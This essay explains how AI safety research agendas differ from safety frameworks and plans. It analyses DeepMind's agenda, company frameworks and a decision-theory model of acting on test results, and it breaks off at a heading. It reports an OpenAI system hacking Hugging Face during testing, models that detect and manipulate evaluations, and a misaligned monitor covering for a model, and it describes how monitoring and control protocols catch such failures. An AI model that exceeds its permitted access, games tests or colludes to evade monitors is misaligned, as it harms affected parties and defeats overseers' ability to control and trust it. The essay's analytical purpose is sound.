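# Why a technical research agenda is not the same as an AI safety plan

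## Agendas, frameworks and plans: what each document does

Companies that build advanced AI systems publish documents about how they intend to keep those systems safe. Some of the documents describe research and others set rules for training and releasing models, and people inside and outside the companies call many of them plans. Two invented statements about the same piece of research make the differences easier to see:

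> We study whether AI assistants can help people check AI work, because checking gets harder.

> If this method misses more than a stated share of planted errors by a stated date, the named officer delays the next training run.

The same team and experiment could support both a research agenda and a safety plan. Researchers take an AI system's output, such as a long computer program, and plant errors in it so that they know what there is to find. A person then looks for the errors with an AI assistant's help, and the researchers count how many the pair missed. Checking is much harder when the program is beyond what the person could have written.

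The statement about studying AI assistants gives the topic and the reason for choosing it. It doesn't require any particular response if the assistants turn out to be useless. The team may try something else, and the company may start its next training run (the long computation that produces a new model) on schedule. The statement about the officer constrains the company a little. An outsider who knew the miss rate and the dates could tell whether the officer had done what the company promised.

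### The companies and the two main risks

A frontier developer is a company, such as ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, that trains AI models at or near the limit of what current models can do. California's Senate Bill 53 also uses the term, requiring every "large frontier developer" to write, publish and comply with a framework that covers, among other things, how the developer judges whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The wording appears in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of company policies by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

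Much of what these companies write about severe harm concerns misuse and misalignment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, defines misuse as a user intentionally instructing an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent. The Insider's Russian-language news report *Anthropic запретила грубое общение с ИИ Claude* describes a mild real case. In September 2026, Anthropic found that staff and contractors of Russian state media were using its AI model Claude to prepare material for outlets such as RT, and blocked four accounts. Shah and colleagues are concerned with more severe harm, such as an AI system helping a hacker attack critical infrastructure.

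Misalignment is an AI system pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. Shah and colleagues describe it slightly differently, as a system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent, where "knowingly" is broad enough to include a bias the model picked up in training. The nearest well-known example is from July 2026, when an OpenAI system hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. The example is imperfect because CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* describes the model as breaking rules while pursuing a goal that people had assigned to it, so the aim may have been intended even though the means plainly were not.

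Misuse and misalignment call for different kinds of evidence. A company can check its defences against misuse by having its own staff try to misuse the model, though a determined outsider may try harder. Misalignment is harder to test for, because the model being tested may be the adversary. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic declines to guarantee that it will keep meeting its recommended standard on misalignment, saying that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. This is partly why so much writing on misalignment consists of research proposals, while rules for misuse have been easier to draft.

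### Research agendas, safety frameworks and safety cases

A research agenda sets out which problems a group will study, by which methods and why. In one example, a DeepMind paper, Shah and colleagues describe their approach as "exploratory". Each line of work in an agenda is a research bet, meaning that the group pursues it because it might succeed. One of DeepMind's bets is using AI to help people supervise AI.

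A safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties dangerous capabilities to tests and safeguards. In outline, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It describes two levels of capability in each area, and staff test each model against them. A model at the "High" level would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI commits to having adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level would bring a kind of threat with no ready precedent, and OpenAI also commits to having safeguards in place while developing it, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

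On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was its first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. By the company's account, Astra with the right tools and access could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems, and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The rating required stronger safeguards. Two months later, OpenAI gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, and released it to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

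METR introduced the idea of frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its policy that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined them later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies that had published one. All twelve frameworks included measures against misuse of a released model, nine set capability thresholds, and only eight set conditions for halting development. So having a framework is weak evidence that a company has said when it would stop development.

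Several companies were also late to add misalignment to their frameworks. When METR listed the threats in the frameworks of Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in December 2025, only DeepMind's list included misalignment. Anthropic's current policy has an entry for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document published in May 2026, includes risk tiers for loss of control. Meta has also added provisions on loss of control, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has a panel of experts grade AI companies on safety.

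A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Shah and colleagues distinguish two kinds of safety case for misuse. A developer can argue that the model is not capable of doing the harm, or it can accept that the model is capable and argue that the safeguards are strong enough, using the results of determined attempts to break them as evidence.

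Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has much the same form under another name. Anthropic divides its argument about misalignment into eight numbered claims. One is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that undetected, severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely. A third is that if some narrower kinds of misalignment did exist, safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic then lists ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. This layout lets a sceptic go straight to the claim they doubt. An agenda gives a sceptic much less to dispute, because the group that wrote it has claimed only that a problem is worth studying.

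### What four developers publish

Not all four companies publish all three kinds of document. The most convenient source on research agendas is Arb Research's survey, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025). Its compilers spent only about two hours on each entry, so work it omits may still exist.

| Developer | Research agenda | Safety framework | Safety case, or nearest document |
|---|---|---|---|
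| Google DeepMind | *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, 2025 | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 (current in July 2026) | Outline within the 2025 agenda |
| Anthropic | Four separate documents in the list by Arb Research, no single agenda | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 8, 2026) | Risk Report, August 2026 |
| OpenAI | "None", according to Arb Research | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 15, 2025); Frontier Governance Framework (May 28, 2026) | Safety cases in use, by the company's own account of November 2026 |
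| Meta | No entry in the list by Arb Research | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, version 2 (current in July 2026) | None identified |

OpenAI's "None" means that the compilers at Arb Research found no document in which the company explains how its safety research fits together. They list about a dozen pieces of that research from 2025 alone, and in place of such a document they point readers to the personal views of one OpenAI researcher, Boaz Barak. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases, and that a model must now pass a safety review before it moves from training to use by employees, and again before it goes to customers.

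OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework for regulators, to explain how its practices fit Californian and European rules. It says its other framework, the Preparedness Framework, is still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had begun rewriting the Preparedness Framework, although the company still cited the April 2025 text when it rated Astra two weeks later.

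Anyone who praises or criticises Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy needs to specify a version, because some revisions have changed the company's central promises. Anthropic has issued nine versions since September 2023, five of them since February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports that the first version committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The current version separates what Anthropic will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not commit the company to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

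### A working definition of a plan

"Plan" has no settled meaning among AI developers and their critics. Here it means a document in which a developer links possible findings to actions, names who decides, and states what would count as success. A plan in this sense has three main parts:

- **Conditional actions** are steps that a developer says in advance it will take if a stated condition holds. The observable condition that sets off such a step is its trigger.
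- **Decision owners** are the named people or bodies with authority to take or refuse a decision.
- **Success criteria** are tests, stated in advance, of whether a piece of work or a safeguard is good enough.

In the invented statement about the officer, the success criterion is a miss rate no higher than the stated share. The trigger is a higher rate on the stated date, the conditional action is delaying the training run, and the decision owner is the officer. Removing any one of these makes the others much less effective. The company could call any result good enough if the statement gave no share, and if it named no officer, everyone might agree that the method had failed while nobody had the authority to delay the run.

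Real documents often have one part and lack another. Anthropic publishes a list of dated safety goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and archives past goals in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). In February 2026 it set a goal of building an in-house method for finding jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model past its safeguards. By January 1, 2027, the method was to perform at least as well as all the outsiders Anthropic rewards for reporting jailbreaks, as judged by a report comparing the two sets of findings. In October Anthropic declared the goal complete. In 24 comparisons, its automated system had matched the best human submission once and beaten it 23 times, taking a day or two each time, while the outsiders had had weeks or months.

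That is a fairly demanding success criterion with a date, although Anthropic itself judged whether it had been met. Anthropic did not write down what it would do if the method fell short, and it describes Roadmap goals in general as "not hard commitments".

Safety frameworks, by contrast, contain many conditional actions, but the triggers mostly concern what a model can do. Astra's skill at hacking triggered a requirement for stronger safeguards. If one of OpenAI's lines of safety research had failed that same week, the failure would not have triggered a threshold for hacking skill. A company can therefore have a research agenda and a strict framework without promising what it will do if the research fails.

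Critics who do not use this three-part definition find the same gaps. In the 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute complains that frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and clear decision authority. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have given conditional support to a pause in AI development, and the institute similarly complains that the proposals do not specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would judge. The institute wants companies to accept firmer limits, so it has a reason to look for these gaps, but anyone can check for them by reading the documents.

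The definition adopted for this analysis is stricter than everyday usage, in which a list of intentions can count as a plan. Some researchers reject it because they think nobody can usefully plan safety research this far in advance.

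## How a research agenda works, and what it leaves undecided

Google DeepMind was the only one of the four developers with a single research agenda in Arb Research's list. That agenda, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, was published by Shah and colleagues in April 2025. People use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely, but Shah and colleagues use it to mean a system at least as good as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

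DeepMind describes its research agenda as exploratory and as "a roadmap rather than a solution", and says that technical work is only half of the picture, with governance as the other half. So it would be unfair to fault the agenda for not being a plan. But people who want to know what DeepMind will do about misalignment are likely to start with it, so it helps to know which parts of a plan it contains.

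### Four risks, two of them set aside

Shah and colleagues group risks by the kind of defence that would work against them. Misuse involves an adversarial user and misalignment an adversarial AI system, while mistakes involve no adversary. In their example of a mistake, an AI system running a power grid lacks the information that a line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line and causes a power cut. Structural risks arise when many people, organisations and AI systems interact, and correcting any one of them would not have prevented the harm. One such risk is the gradual handover of political and economic decisions to AI systems.

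The group sets mistakes aside because it expects ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and releasing a system in stages, to deal with most of them. These practices have already made severe harm from human error extremely unlikely, although the group admits that this is partly because "severe" is a high bar. It names two exceptions, military uses and research into new technologies, where a single error could be disastrous. The group also leaves out structural risks, because each needs its own response, often a new norm or institution, which one company can't supply.

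The group also postpones dealing with some risks, such as goal drift, until there is more evidence about the abilities that would create them. A system's aims might change as it reasons and learns in use, which could undo what its training achieved. In April 2025 Shah and colleagues thought that models were too poor at learning on the fly for this to matter soon, and they cited ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. Later models have scored much higher on the first version of the puzzles. These scores don't show that a model's goals will drift, but they remove one of the reasons for waiting. The group had recommended watching models' ability to learn on the fly to notice when the risk became more plausible, but it didn't name a score, or any other sign, that would end the postponement.

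The agenda also omits a line between severe and lesser harm, this time on purpose. A crash involving one self-driving car is too small to count, and the permanent destruction of humanity clearly does count. The group thinks society, not DeepMind, should decide where the line falls in between. That is a respectable position, but it means that anyone applying the agenda can't use it to tell which of the harms in between count as severe.

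### Five assumptions about how AI will develop

The agenda rests on five assumptions:

- Current methods, which rely on learning from large amounts of data and computing power, will remain dominant for the foreseeable future.
- AI abilities will not stop at the human level.
- Nobody knows when very capable systems will arrive, but 2030 is plausible.
- AI may speed up AI research, perhaps dramatically.
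- General abilities will not make large sudden jumps, relative to the computing power and research effort that go into them.

The 2030 date explains much of what DeepMind chose to study. Shah and colleagues want an "anytime" approach, one that a company could add to its existing training process at short notice. They therefore leave out slower work that might give stronger guarantees, such as mathematical proofs about software, though they say this work deserves funding.

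They do say what would follow if current methods stopped being dominant. If progress stalled, much of the research would become less relevant, but the danger would also be less pressing. If a different kind of AI replaced today's, many of their proposals would no longer be appropriate and they would have to "fundamentally reconsider" the approach. This is honest, and it is a kind of response to failure, but an outsider couldn't tell from it what DeepMind would do next, or whether it would keep training models while it reconsidered.

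The assumption about sudden jumps is easier to check. The group can tolerate jumps as long as they are rare, confined to narrow abilities and not so large that a model goes from complete inability to reliable success in one step. When the group searched past results for tasks on which performance had jumped from chance to above 90%, it found only a few. One was the performance of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on mathematical word problems after training computation increased more than tenfold. The group cautions that researchers can often make a jump look smooth by picking a different measure, but they may know which measure to pick only after the jump has happened.

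### Training a model to have the intended aims

DeepMind has two lines of defence against misalignment. One is to train a model that pursues the aims its developers intended, and the other is to limit the damage if that training fails.

Training requires someone to tell good outputs from bad ones, and this gets harder once the model knows more than the person judging it. Amplified oversight is research on using AI systems to help with the judging. The goal is feedback as good as a person would give if they understood all the model's reasons for an output and had unlimited time to reflect. Nobody could directly measure how far a method falls short of this ideal.

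In this area, Shah and colleagues plan to work most heavily on debate, in which two copies of a model argue in front of a human judge and each tries to expose flaws in the other's output. If the output is a contract several thousand pages long, a lawyer would need a very long time to check it all, but if one copy points to a few faulty lines, the judge can read just those. Debate works only if it is easier for a model to refute a lie than to get away with one.

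Complexity theory, which studies how hard problems are to solve, gives some reason to think debate could work. A judge with limited time can settle far harder problems by watching an ideal debate than by checking an answer alone, because the debaters pick out one path through an enormous tree of possible arguments and the judge has to follow only that path. However, a dishonest debater could affirm a claim on one path and deny it on another. A proposed fix, cross-examination, lets the opponent wipe the debater's memory of the current argument and ask it to commit to an answer. A debater can also break a claim into many smaller ones so that one is false but neither side knows which, and this weakness has no fix yet.

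The experiments are much less encouraging than the theory. Parrish and colleagues ran two studies in 2022 with human debaters and judges, and debate did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy in either. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate helped when the debaters were strong humans, but not when GPT-4 replaced them. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested AI debaters with a weaker AI as the judge. When the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate did not significantly beat asking the judge the question without a debate. Arnesen and colleagues (2024) trained models to debate, and the judge's accuracy rose by about 4%.

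Shah and colleagues report all of these results and still choose debate. The main alternative they discuss is to train a strong model on flawed feedback and hope it generalises better than its teachers. They are more hopeful about improving the feedback than about controlling how a model generalises, which is a good reason to pursue debate as research. Their account of the next steps includes harder theory and more realistic experiments, but no result that would make them give up debate.

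Even perfect feedback would cover only the situations that came up in training, so a model could behave well in all of those and badly in a rare one that didn't. Robust training tries to fill the gaps by searching for inputs that make the model fail and then training it on them. If the failures disappear, the model may have improved, or it may have learned to fail in ways that the AI system judging it can't detect. The group therefore recommends checking the finished model with techniques that weren't used to train it.

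### Limiting the damage from a misaligned model

DeepMind borrows its second line of defence from computer security. Its researchers would treat the model as an untrusted insider and give it only the access it needs. For example, an AI system that writes code might be allowed to read the internet but change only a short list of sites. A human engineer couldn't work under that restriction because their job is broader. Shah and colleagues call their thinking here "particularly tentative".

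They describe monitoring in more detail. An AI monitor that uses little compute reads everything the model does and passes suspicious cases to monitors that use more, with amplified oversight at the top. The first monitor could be misaligned too and cover for the model, but the group thinks testing is especially useful against this. To hide a particular kind of bad behaviour, a monitor would have to consistently fail to report it, because flagging it half the time would probably expose the model. Researchers can therefore slightly alter real records to include a failure and see whether the monitor reports it.

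When a monitor reports something, the group lists three main responses: staff can shut the model down, audit the incident, or have the system replace the suspicious action with a safer one. Shutting down is disruptive and requires great confidence in the monitor, so an audit will usually come first. Replacement is difficult because doing nothing isn't always safe, as when a self-driving car is heading for a wall and someone or something has to steer it away.

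These are conditional actions as defined earlier, triggered by the monitor's report. But they deal with one model on one occasion. They don't settle what the company should do if its monitors find serious problems in every new model, or if researchers conclude that monitoring doesn't work.

The second line of defence is also a poor substitute for the first in safety research. DeepMind expects AI systems to eventually do much of the research needed to make their successors safe. A model with the intended aims would try its best at this, but a misaligned model under guard might not, and people would find it hard to check whether it had sabotaged novel research. A company with only the second defence might therefore avoid a disaster today without getting any closer to a safe successor.

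### The outline of a safety case

DeepMind ends with a sketch of how these methods might support a safety case. For misalignment, Shah and colleagues describe four kinds of argument:

- **Inability:** the model couldn't cause severe harm even if it tried.
- **Supervision:** people or monitors would notice a harmful output and stop it in time.
- **Incentives:** the training process gave the model the intended aims.
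- **Understanding:** researchers know the model's inner workings well enough to certify that its outputs are safe.

In April 2025 the group thought inability was the appropriate argument for current models but might "stop applying soon". Arguments from incentives had a serious gap, because nobody knew how to show that training had covered enough of the situations a model would meet. The group said it was far from having any argument based on understanding.

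The equivalent work on misuse is more advanced, but DeepMind, to its credit, admits to a gap there as well. Researchers can attack a model's safeguards and measure how hard they are to break, but they have no well-developed way to turn that measurement into a number that they could use to decide clearly whether to release the model. This gap affects whether a safety case can show that a safeguard is good enough.

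### What DeepMind specifies and what it doesn't

The table covers the agenda's discussion of each main component. "None" means the discussion doesn't include the item, although DeepMind may have settled it elsewhere. DeepMind puts its misuse strategy into practice, for example, through a separate document, the Frontier Safety Framework.

| Component | Reason | Method | Date | Threshold | Owner | Response to failure |
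|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | Yes | Review of evidence | Looks ahead to 2030 | Rough description of a dangerous jump | None | Reconsider the approach |
| Preventing misuse | Yes | Test abilities, add safeguards, try to break them | Tied to forecasts of dangerous abilities | Required, but no scores | Separate testing team advised | Strengthen safeguards |
| Amplified oversight | Yes | Mainly debate | Possible impact in "the next few years" | An ideal, with no score | None | Rely on the second line of defence |
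| Robust training | Yes | Find failures and train on them | None | None | None | Rely on the second line of defence |
| Monitoring | Yes | Cheap monitors pass cases upwards | None | "Extremely high" precision before shutdown | None | Shut down, audit or replace |
| Security | Yes | Limit access, isolate the model | None | None | None | Use logs to detect attacks and recover |
| Safety cases for misalignment | Yes | Four kinds of argument | None | None | None | Try another kind of argument |

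The columns for reasons and methods are full, and the agenda itself covers both over many pages. Few of the dates and thresholds are firm. The column for owners is almost empty, though an outsider can partly fill it from other sources. Arb Research lists DeepMind teams for amplified oversight, interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) and loss of control. That makes it fairly clear who does the research, but not who would act on a bad result.

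The last column is fuller than critics of research agendas might expect, but nearly every response in it is another technical measure or more research. DeepMind's interpretability work is an example. One popular tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, in the hope that each will stand for something a person can recognise. In 2025 Lewis Smith and colleagues at DeepMind published *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, an update listed by Arb Research. The team had found the tool disappointing and moved its effort elsewhere. This is a sensible way to run research, but it required nothing from the people who decide when DeepMind trains or releases a model.

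### What research agendas are good for

An agenda can be useful without being a plan. It helps a group divide its effort, and DeepMind's choice of debate is a good example because the reasons for it are written down. A researcher who thinks the theory behind debate is irrelevant to real models can see which reasons to challenge.

Readers can also examine the agenda's assumptions. To argue that AI might greatly accelerate AI research, Shah and colleagues use an economic model in which the crucial quantity is the return to research effort, *r*. If AI does all the research using a fixed stock of computers, software improves faster and faster when *r* is above 1, and the rate of improvement falls when *r* is below 1. Erdil and colleagues (2024) estimated *r* at 0.83 for computer chess, the area with the best data, with a standard error of 0.15. Their median estimates for other areas were above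 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. Shah and colleagues conclude that acceleration is plausible and worth preparing for. A reader could consider it unlikely based on the same figures, which would be harder to do if DeepMind had only announced its conclusion.

Publishing a method also lets other researchers attack it, and in this field attacks are often the best evidence available. At a 2018 conference, many researchers presented defences for image-recognition systems that relied on the same technique. Within months, Athalye and colleagues examined seven of these defences, completely broke six and partly broke the other. If the designs had stayed private, their designers might have continued to trust them.

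### How other developers' research compares

Shah and colleagues consider their approach most similar to one that Anthropic described in 2023, though they put much more emphasis on robust training, monitoring and security. Anthropic has since spread its thinking over several documents. The compilers at Arb Research label the four they found "directions", "bumpers", "checklist" and "an old vague view". In 2025, Anthropic's alignment science team published a set of recommended research directions. Such documents are informative, but readers get little help in working out how they fit together and which of them is current.

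OpenAI once had a distinctive public approach. In 2022 Jan Leike and colleagues set out a strategy centred on automating alignment research, or building AI systems that could do the work of making later systems safe. DeepMind's researchers also want to automate this research where they can, but as a way to speed it up rather than as the main goal. By 2025 Leike was leading a team at Anthropic, and Arb Research found no named successor to Superalignment, the OpenAI team that had pursued the strategy. The finding that OpenAI had no public alignment agenda dates from that year, and the company may have published one since.

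OpenAI seems to have kept doing safety research without an agenda, since Arb Research lists almost as many pieces of safety work from it in 2025 as from DeepMind. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, offered a possible explanation when he said of researchers that "they're going to work on what they're going to work on, and that's that". If he is right, an agenda might have described what OpenAI's staff were already doing without changing much of it.

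### Why several research bets are better than one

The usual argument for an agenda with many lines of work is that some will fail and the group doesn't know which. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how far this argument goes. Suppose that a developer has three research bets, with chances of success of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and that any one success would be enough. If the bets are independent, the chance that all three fail is:

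0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21

The best single bet would have failed half the time, so spreading the effort has helped a lot. Now suppose that all three bets also depend on one shared assumption, such as the continued dominance of current AI methods. The assumption holds with probability 0.8, and the chances of success above apply only when it does. If it fails, everything fails with it:

0.2 + (0.8 × 0.21) = 0.368

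The chance of ending up with nothing has risen from about one in five to more than one in three. Adding bets that rest on the same assumption can't bring it below 0.2, because they would all fail if the assumption did. A fourth such bet, with a 0.5 chance of success, would lower the figure to 0.284. A bet that didn't depend on the assumption would lower it further, to about 0.258, even with only a 0.3 chance of success. This is a reason to fund some of the slower, more theoretical work that DeepMind left out of its agenda, at least where that work would still apply if people built AI differently.

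DeepMind's chances are probably worse than the calculation suggests, because some of its research directions depend on others. Robust training requires a reliable way to tell good behaviour from bad, and amplified oversight is supposed to provide it. If the two had chances of 0.5 and 0.4, the chance of success would be 0.7 if either were enough, but only 0.2 if DeepMind needed both. The second line of defence is more independent, but it too relies on amplified oversight for the hardest cases.

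A good research portfolio can make it less likely that a developer will need a method and not have one. It doesn't help the developer decide what to do if that happens. Someone at the company would have to choose whether to train the next model without one, and Shah and colleagues left most questions of that kind to governance, which their agenda doesn't cover.

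## What turns research findings into a plan

Deciding whether to train a model without a proven safety method is a choice under uncertainty. Decision theory, the mathematical study of such choices, defines precisely what research can contribute to them, which makes it easier to state how an agenda differs from a plan.

In decision theory, a policy is a function from what someone observes to what they do. If S is the set of results that a test could give and A is the set of available actions, a policy π picks one action in A for each result in S:

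π: S → A

"Take an umbrella if the forecast gives more than a 50% chance of rain" is a policy. "Never take an umbrella" is also a policy, although following it doesn't require looking at the forecast. When observations arrive over time, a policy can depend on all of them so far, as in "delay after a failed test, and resume after two passes".

A research agenda concerns which results a lab will be able to see. DeepMind made a choice of this kind when it decided to work mainly on debate, but its agenda didn't include a policy for acting on the results. A plan, as the term is used here, contains such a policy and names the person or body that will carry it out.

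### When a finding is worth having

Decision theorists call the benefit of seeing a result before acting the value of information. For actions a and results s, it is:

E[max over a of E(value of a | s)] − max over a of E(value of a)

In the first term, the developer sees the result and then takes the action with the highest expected value, and the outer E averages over the possible results. The second term is the highest expected value the developer can get without seeing the result. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* cites work from as early as 1959 that measured the value of information in money, ignoring attitudes to risk. That would be a poor way to treat a catastrophe, so the values in the example below already include how bad each outcome is.

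The lecture slide *Value-of-Information* states the rule bluntly: "There is no value-of-information if you will not change your decision." *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) proves that the value is zero exactly when an action that was best before the result is still a best choice after every possible result. An experiment whose results could not change the decision may still teach researchers a great deal, and may lead to a better experiment, but it contributes nothing to that decision.

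Suppose a developer has a safety method and must decide whether to proceed with a new model or delay it. Proceeding is worth +10 if the method works and −100 if it doesn't, and delay is worth 0. The method has a 90% chance of working. The developer can run a test of the method that gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether or not the method works.

It helps to imagine 1,000 developers in this position. The method works for 900 of them, and 810 of those pass the test. It doesn't work for the other 100, and 10 of those pass by mistake. That makes 820 passes and 180 fails. If all the developers who pass proceed and all the others delay, the average value is:

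(810 × 10 − 10 × 100) / 1,000 = 7.1

If all 1,000 proceed whatever the test says, the average is:

(900 × 10 − 100 × 100) / 1,000 = −1

| Policy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Delay, with no test | 0 |
| Proceed, with no test | −1 |
| Run the test and proceed only on a pass | 7.1 |
| Run the test and proceed whatever it says | −1 |

The best option without a test is to delay, so the value of information is 7.1 − 0 = 7.1. A perfect test would be worth 9. The developer in the last row ran the same test as the developer in the row above, perhaps at great expense, but gained nothing from it.

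A failed test is weaker evidence than it may seem. Although the test is right 90% of the time, 90 of the 180 developers who fail have a method that works, so a fail leaves the odds at 50–50. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) has a medical example of the same effect. If 1% of people have a condition and a test for it is right 95% of the time, most people who test positive are healthy. A developer who fails would therefore be right to say that the method may well be fine. Proceeding would still be a bad decision, worth −45 on average, because the possible loss is ten times the possible gain.

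The same lecture notes prove that average confidence after a test, with each result weighted by its probability, must equal confidence before the test. In the example, a pass raises the developer's confidence from 90% to about 99%, so a fail has to lower it. Any informative test could therefore lower the developer's confidence, and a developer that describes only what it will do after good results has left that case out.

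Outsiders would struggle to tell the good policy from the bad one by watching what a developer does. The test passes 82% of the time, and when it passes, developers proceed under either policy. Unless a company publishes its policy, its critics may have to wait for a failed test to find out which one it has.

### When ignoring a test is reasonable

The example shows roughly when it can be rational to ignore a test result. With these values, proceeding is better than delaying only if the probability that the method works is above 10/11, or about 0.909.

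A very confident developer might stay above that line even after a fail. If it was 99% sure the method worked before the test, a fail would lower its confidence to about 92%, and it should still proceed. A very weak test can also be useless in the original case. If the test were right only 52% of the time, a pass would raise the developer's confidence from 90% to about 90.7%. The test would be slightly informative, but the developer should delay either way.

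The assumption that delay is worth 0 is more contentious. Shah and colleagues point out that if an incautious developer races ahead, restraint by the others may accomplish little. A company that believes this might give delay a negative value. But ignoring the test would make sense only if delay were worse than −45, the value of proceeding after a fail. That is nearly half as bad as proceeding with a method that doesn't work. Some people at AI companies may believe that falling behind a rival would be that bad, but it is a strong claim, and a company that relies on it should say so.

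Some steps would be useful if all the leading companies took them together, but would achieve little and put a company at a disadvantage if it acted alone. AI Lab Watch, a website that scores AI companies on safety, suggests that a company could commit to taking such a step on condition that the others do too, and explain what assurance it would need. A company that delays would then lose less ground, because its rivals would have stopped as well.

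All of this assumes that people can put rough numbers on the probabilities. Many in AI safety doubt that they can, and some planning methods are designed to work without them. But the basic condition doesn't depend on exact figures. Someone who can't say whether the method works with probability 0.9 or 0.6 can still say whether a failed test would make them delay.

### Research that creates new methods

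However, research creates methods as well as testing them, so an agenda can have value even when nobody is obliged to act on its findings.

This is correct, as the same example shows. Suppose a research team improves the method so that it works with probability 0.95. Proceeding without a test is now worth 9.5 − 5 = 4.5, up from −1. The developer's executives are much better off, even though they never had to read a research paper or agree to a condition.

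Amplified oversight has real cases of this kind. Shah and colleagues describe 2024 work in which McAleese and colleagues trained models to criticise code written by other models. People who used these models caught more bugs than people who worked alone. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues found that critiques from a model helped people notice problems in written summaries. A company could adopt either tool now without having a safety plan.

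The policy still matters with the improved method, because a developer that always proceeds has a 5% chance of the −100 outcome. If it ran the 90% accurate test on the improved method and proceeded only on a pass, the expected value would rise from 4.5 to 8.05. So in this case, both the better method and the willingness to act on a test are worth having.

Research can also add a new option without improving the old one. Suppose it allows a restricted release of the model, worth 5 whether or not the original method works. The developer's best result with the test rises from 7.1 to 8, because it can now use the restricted release after a fail. The value of the test falls from 7.1 to 3, because the developer could now get 5 without it. *Making Information More Valuable* (2022) shows more generally that adding options makes information more valuable if the action that was best before the evidence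 is still best. If a new option takes its place, as the restricted release does here, information can become more or less valuable.

This gives defenders of research agendas a better argument than saying that research is useful in general. If a team finds a cheap and safe fallback, the company has less need for a strict policy on the original method. But the argument works only once the fallback exists. In April 2025, both of DeepMind's lines of defence against misalignment had large unsolved problems, so the company did not yet have such a fallback.

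### Why a company would settle the matter in advance

An ideally rational developer could make this decision without a policy written in advance. It would see the failed test, calculate that proceeding was worth −45, and delay.

Companies differ a lot from this ideal developer. By the time a result arrives, a company may have booked the computers, told investors about the new model and seen a rival release one. The people who favour proceeding will probably look for flaws in the test, and they will find some because real tests have flaws. A company that sets its threshold before the test has to choose it without knowing whether the result will allow it to proceed.

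The philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of planning fits this problem well. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) describes people's plans as usually partial. A plan settles some practical question in advance. The person still has to work out how to carry it out, but the plan rules out some of the possible ways and guides what they do. Someone who has decided to earn a law degree still has to choose an area of law, but no longer has to consider jobs that would make study impossible.

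A company's plan could be partial in the same way. The company might decide that the next training run will wait if the oversight method fails, but leave open what the researchers will try next. That would rule out training now and fixing the method later. On Bratman's account, people can have a plan without knowing the details, which answers the common worry that nobody can foresee the details of research.

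Someone with a plan can still change it for a good reason. If the law student learns something that gives them conclusive reason to leave criminal law for another area, refusing to switch would be stubbornness. Bratman contrasts this with an example from Jean-Paul Sartre, in which a young man must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. He decides to stay, then changes his mind without any new reason, though he regards neither option as better. Bratman thinks the man would govern his life better over time by keeping to his decision. A company would be doing something similar if it dropped a threshold because the date had come and the delay now looked painful. Finding out that half the test questions were defective would be a good reason to change the threshold.

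*Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026), a conference abstract, criticises Bratman's theory from the perspective of reinforcement learning, in which agents make choices and observe the outcomes. It disputes his claim that forming an intention comes before planning and ends deliberation. This may be a good objection to his account of how human minds work, but it matters less for a company's plan, which can include a point at which the company reviews the outcome and reconsiders.

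A written plan also helps people act together. According to Bratman, people share an intention when, among other things, each intends their own part to fit with the others' and they all know this about one another. If a safety team expects a failed test to delay training but the engineers have never heard of the test, the company doesn't have a shared plan, even if the safety team has written one.

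### Announcing a plan and making a promise

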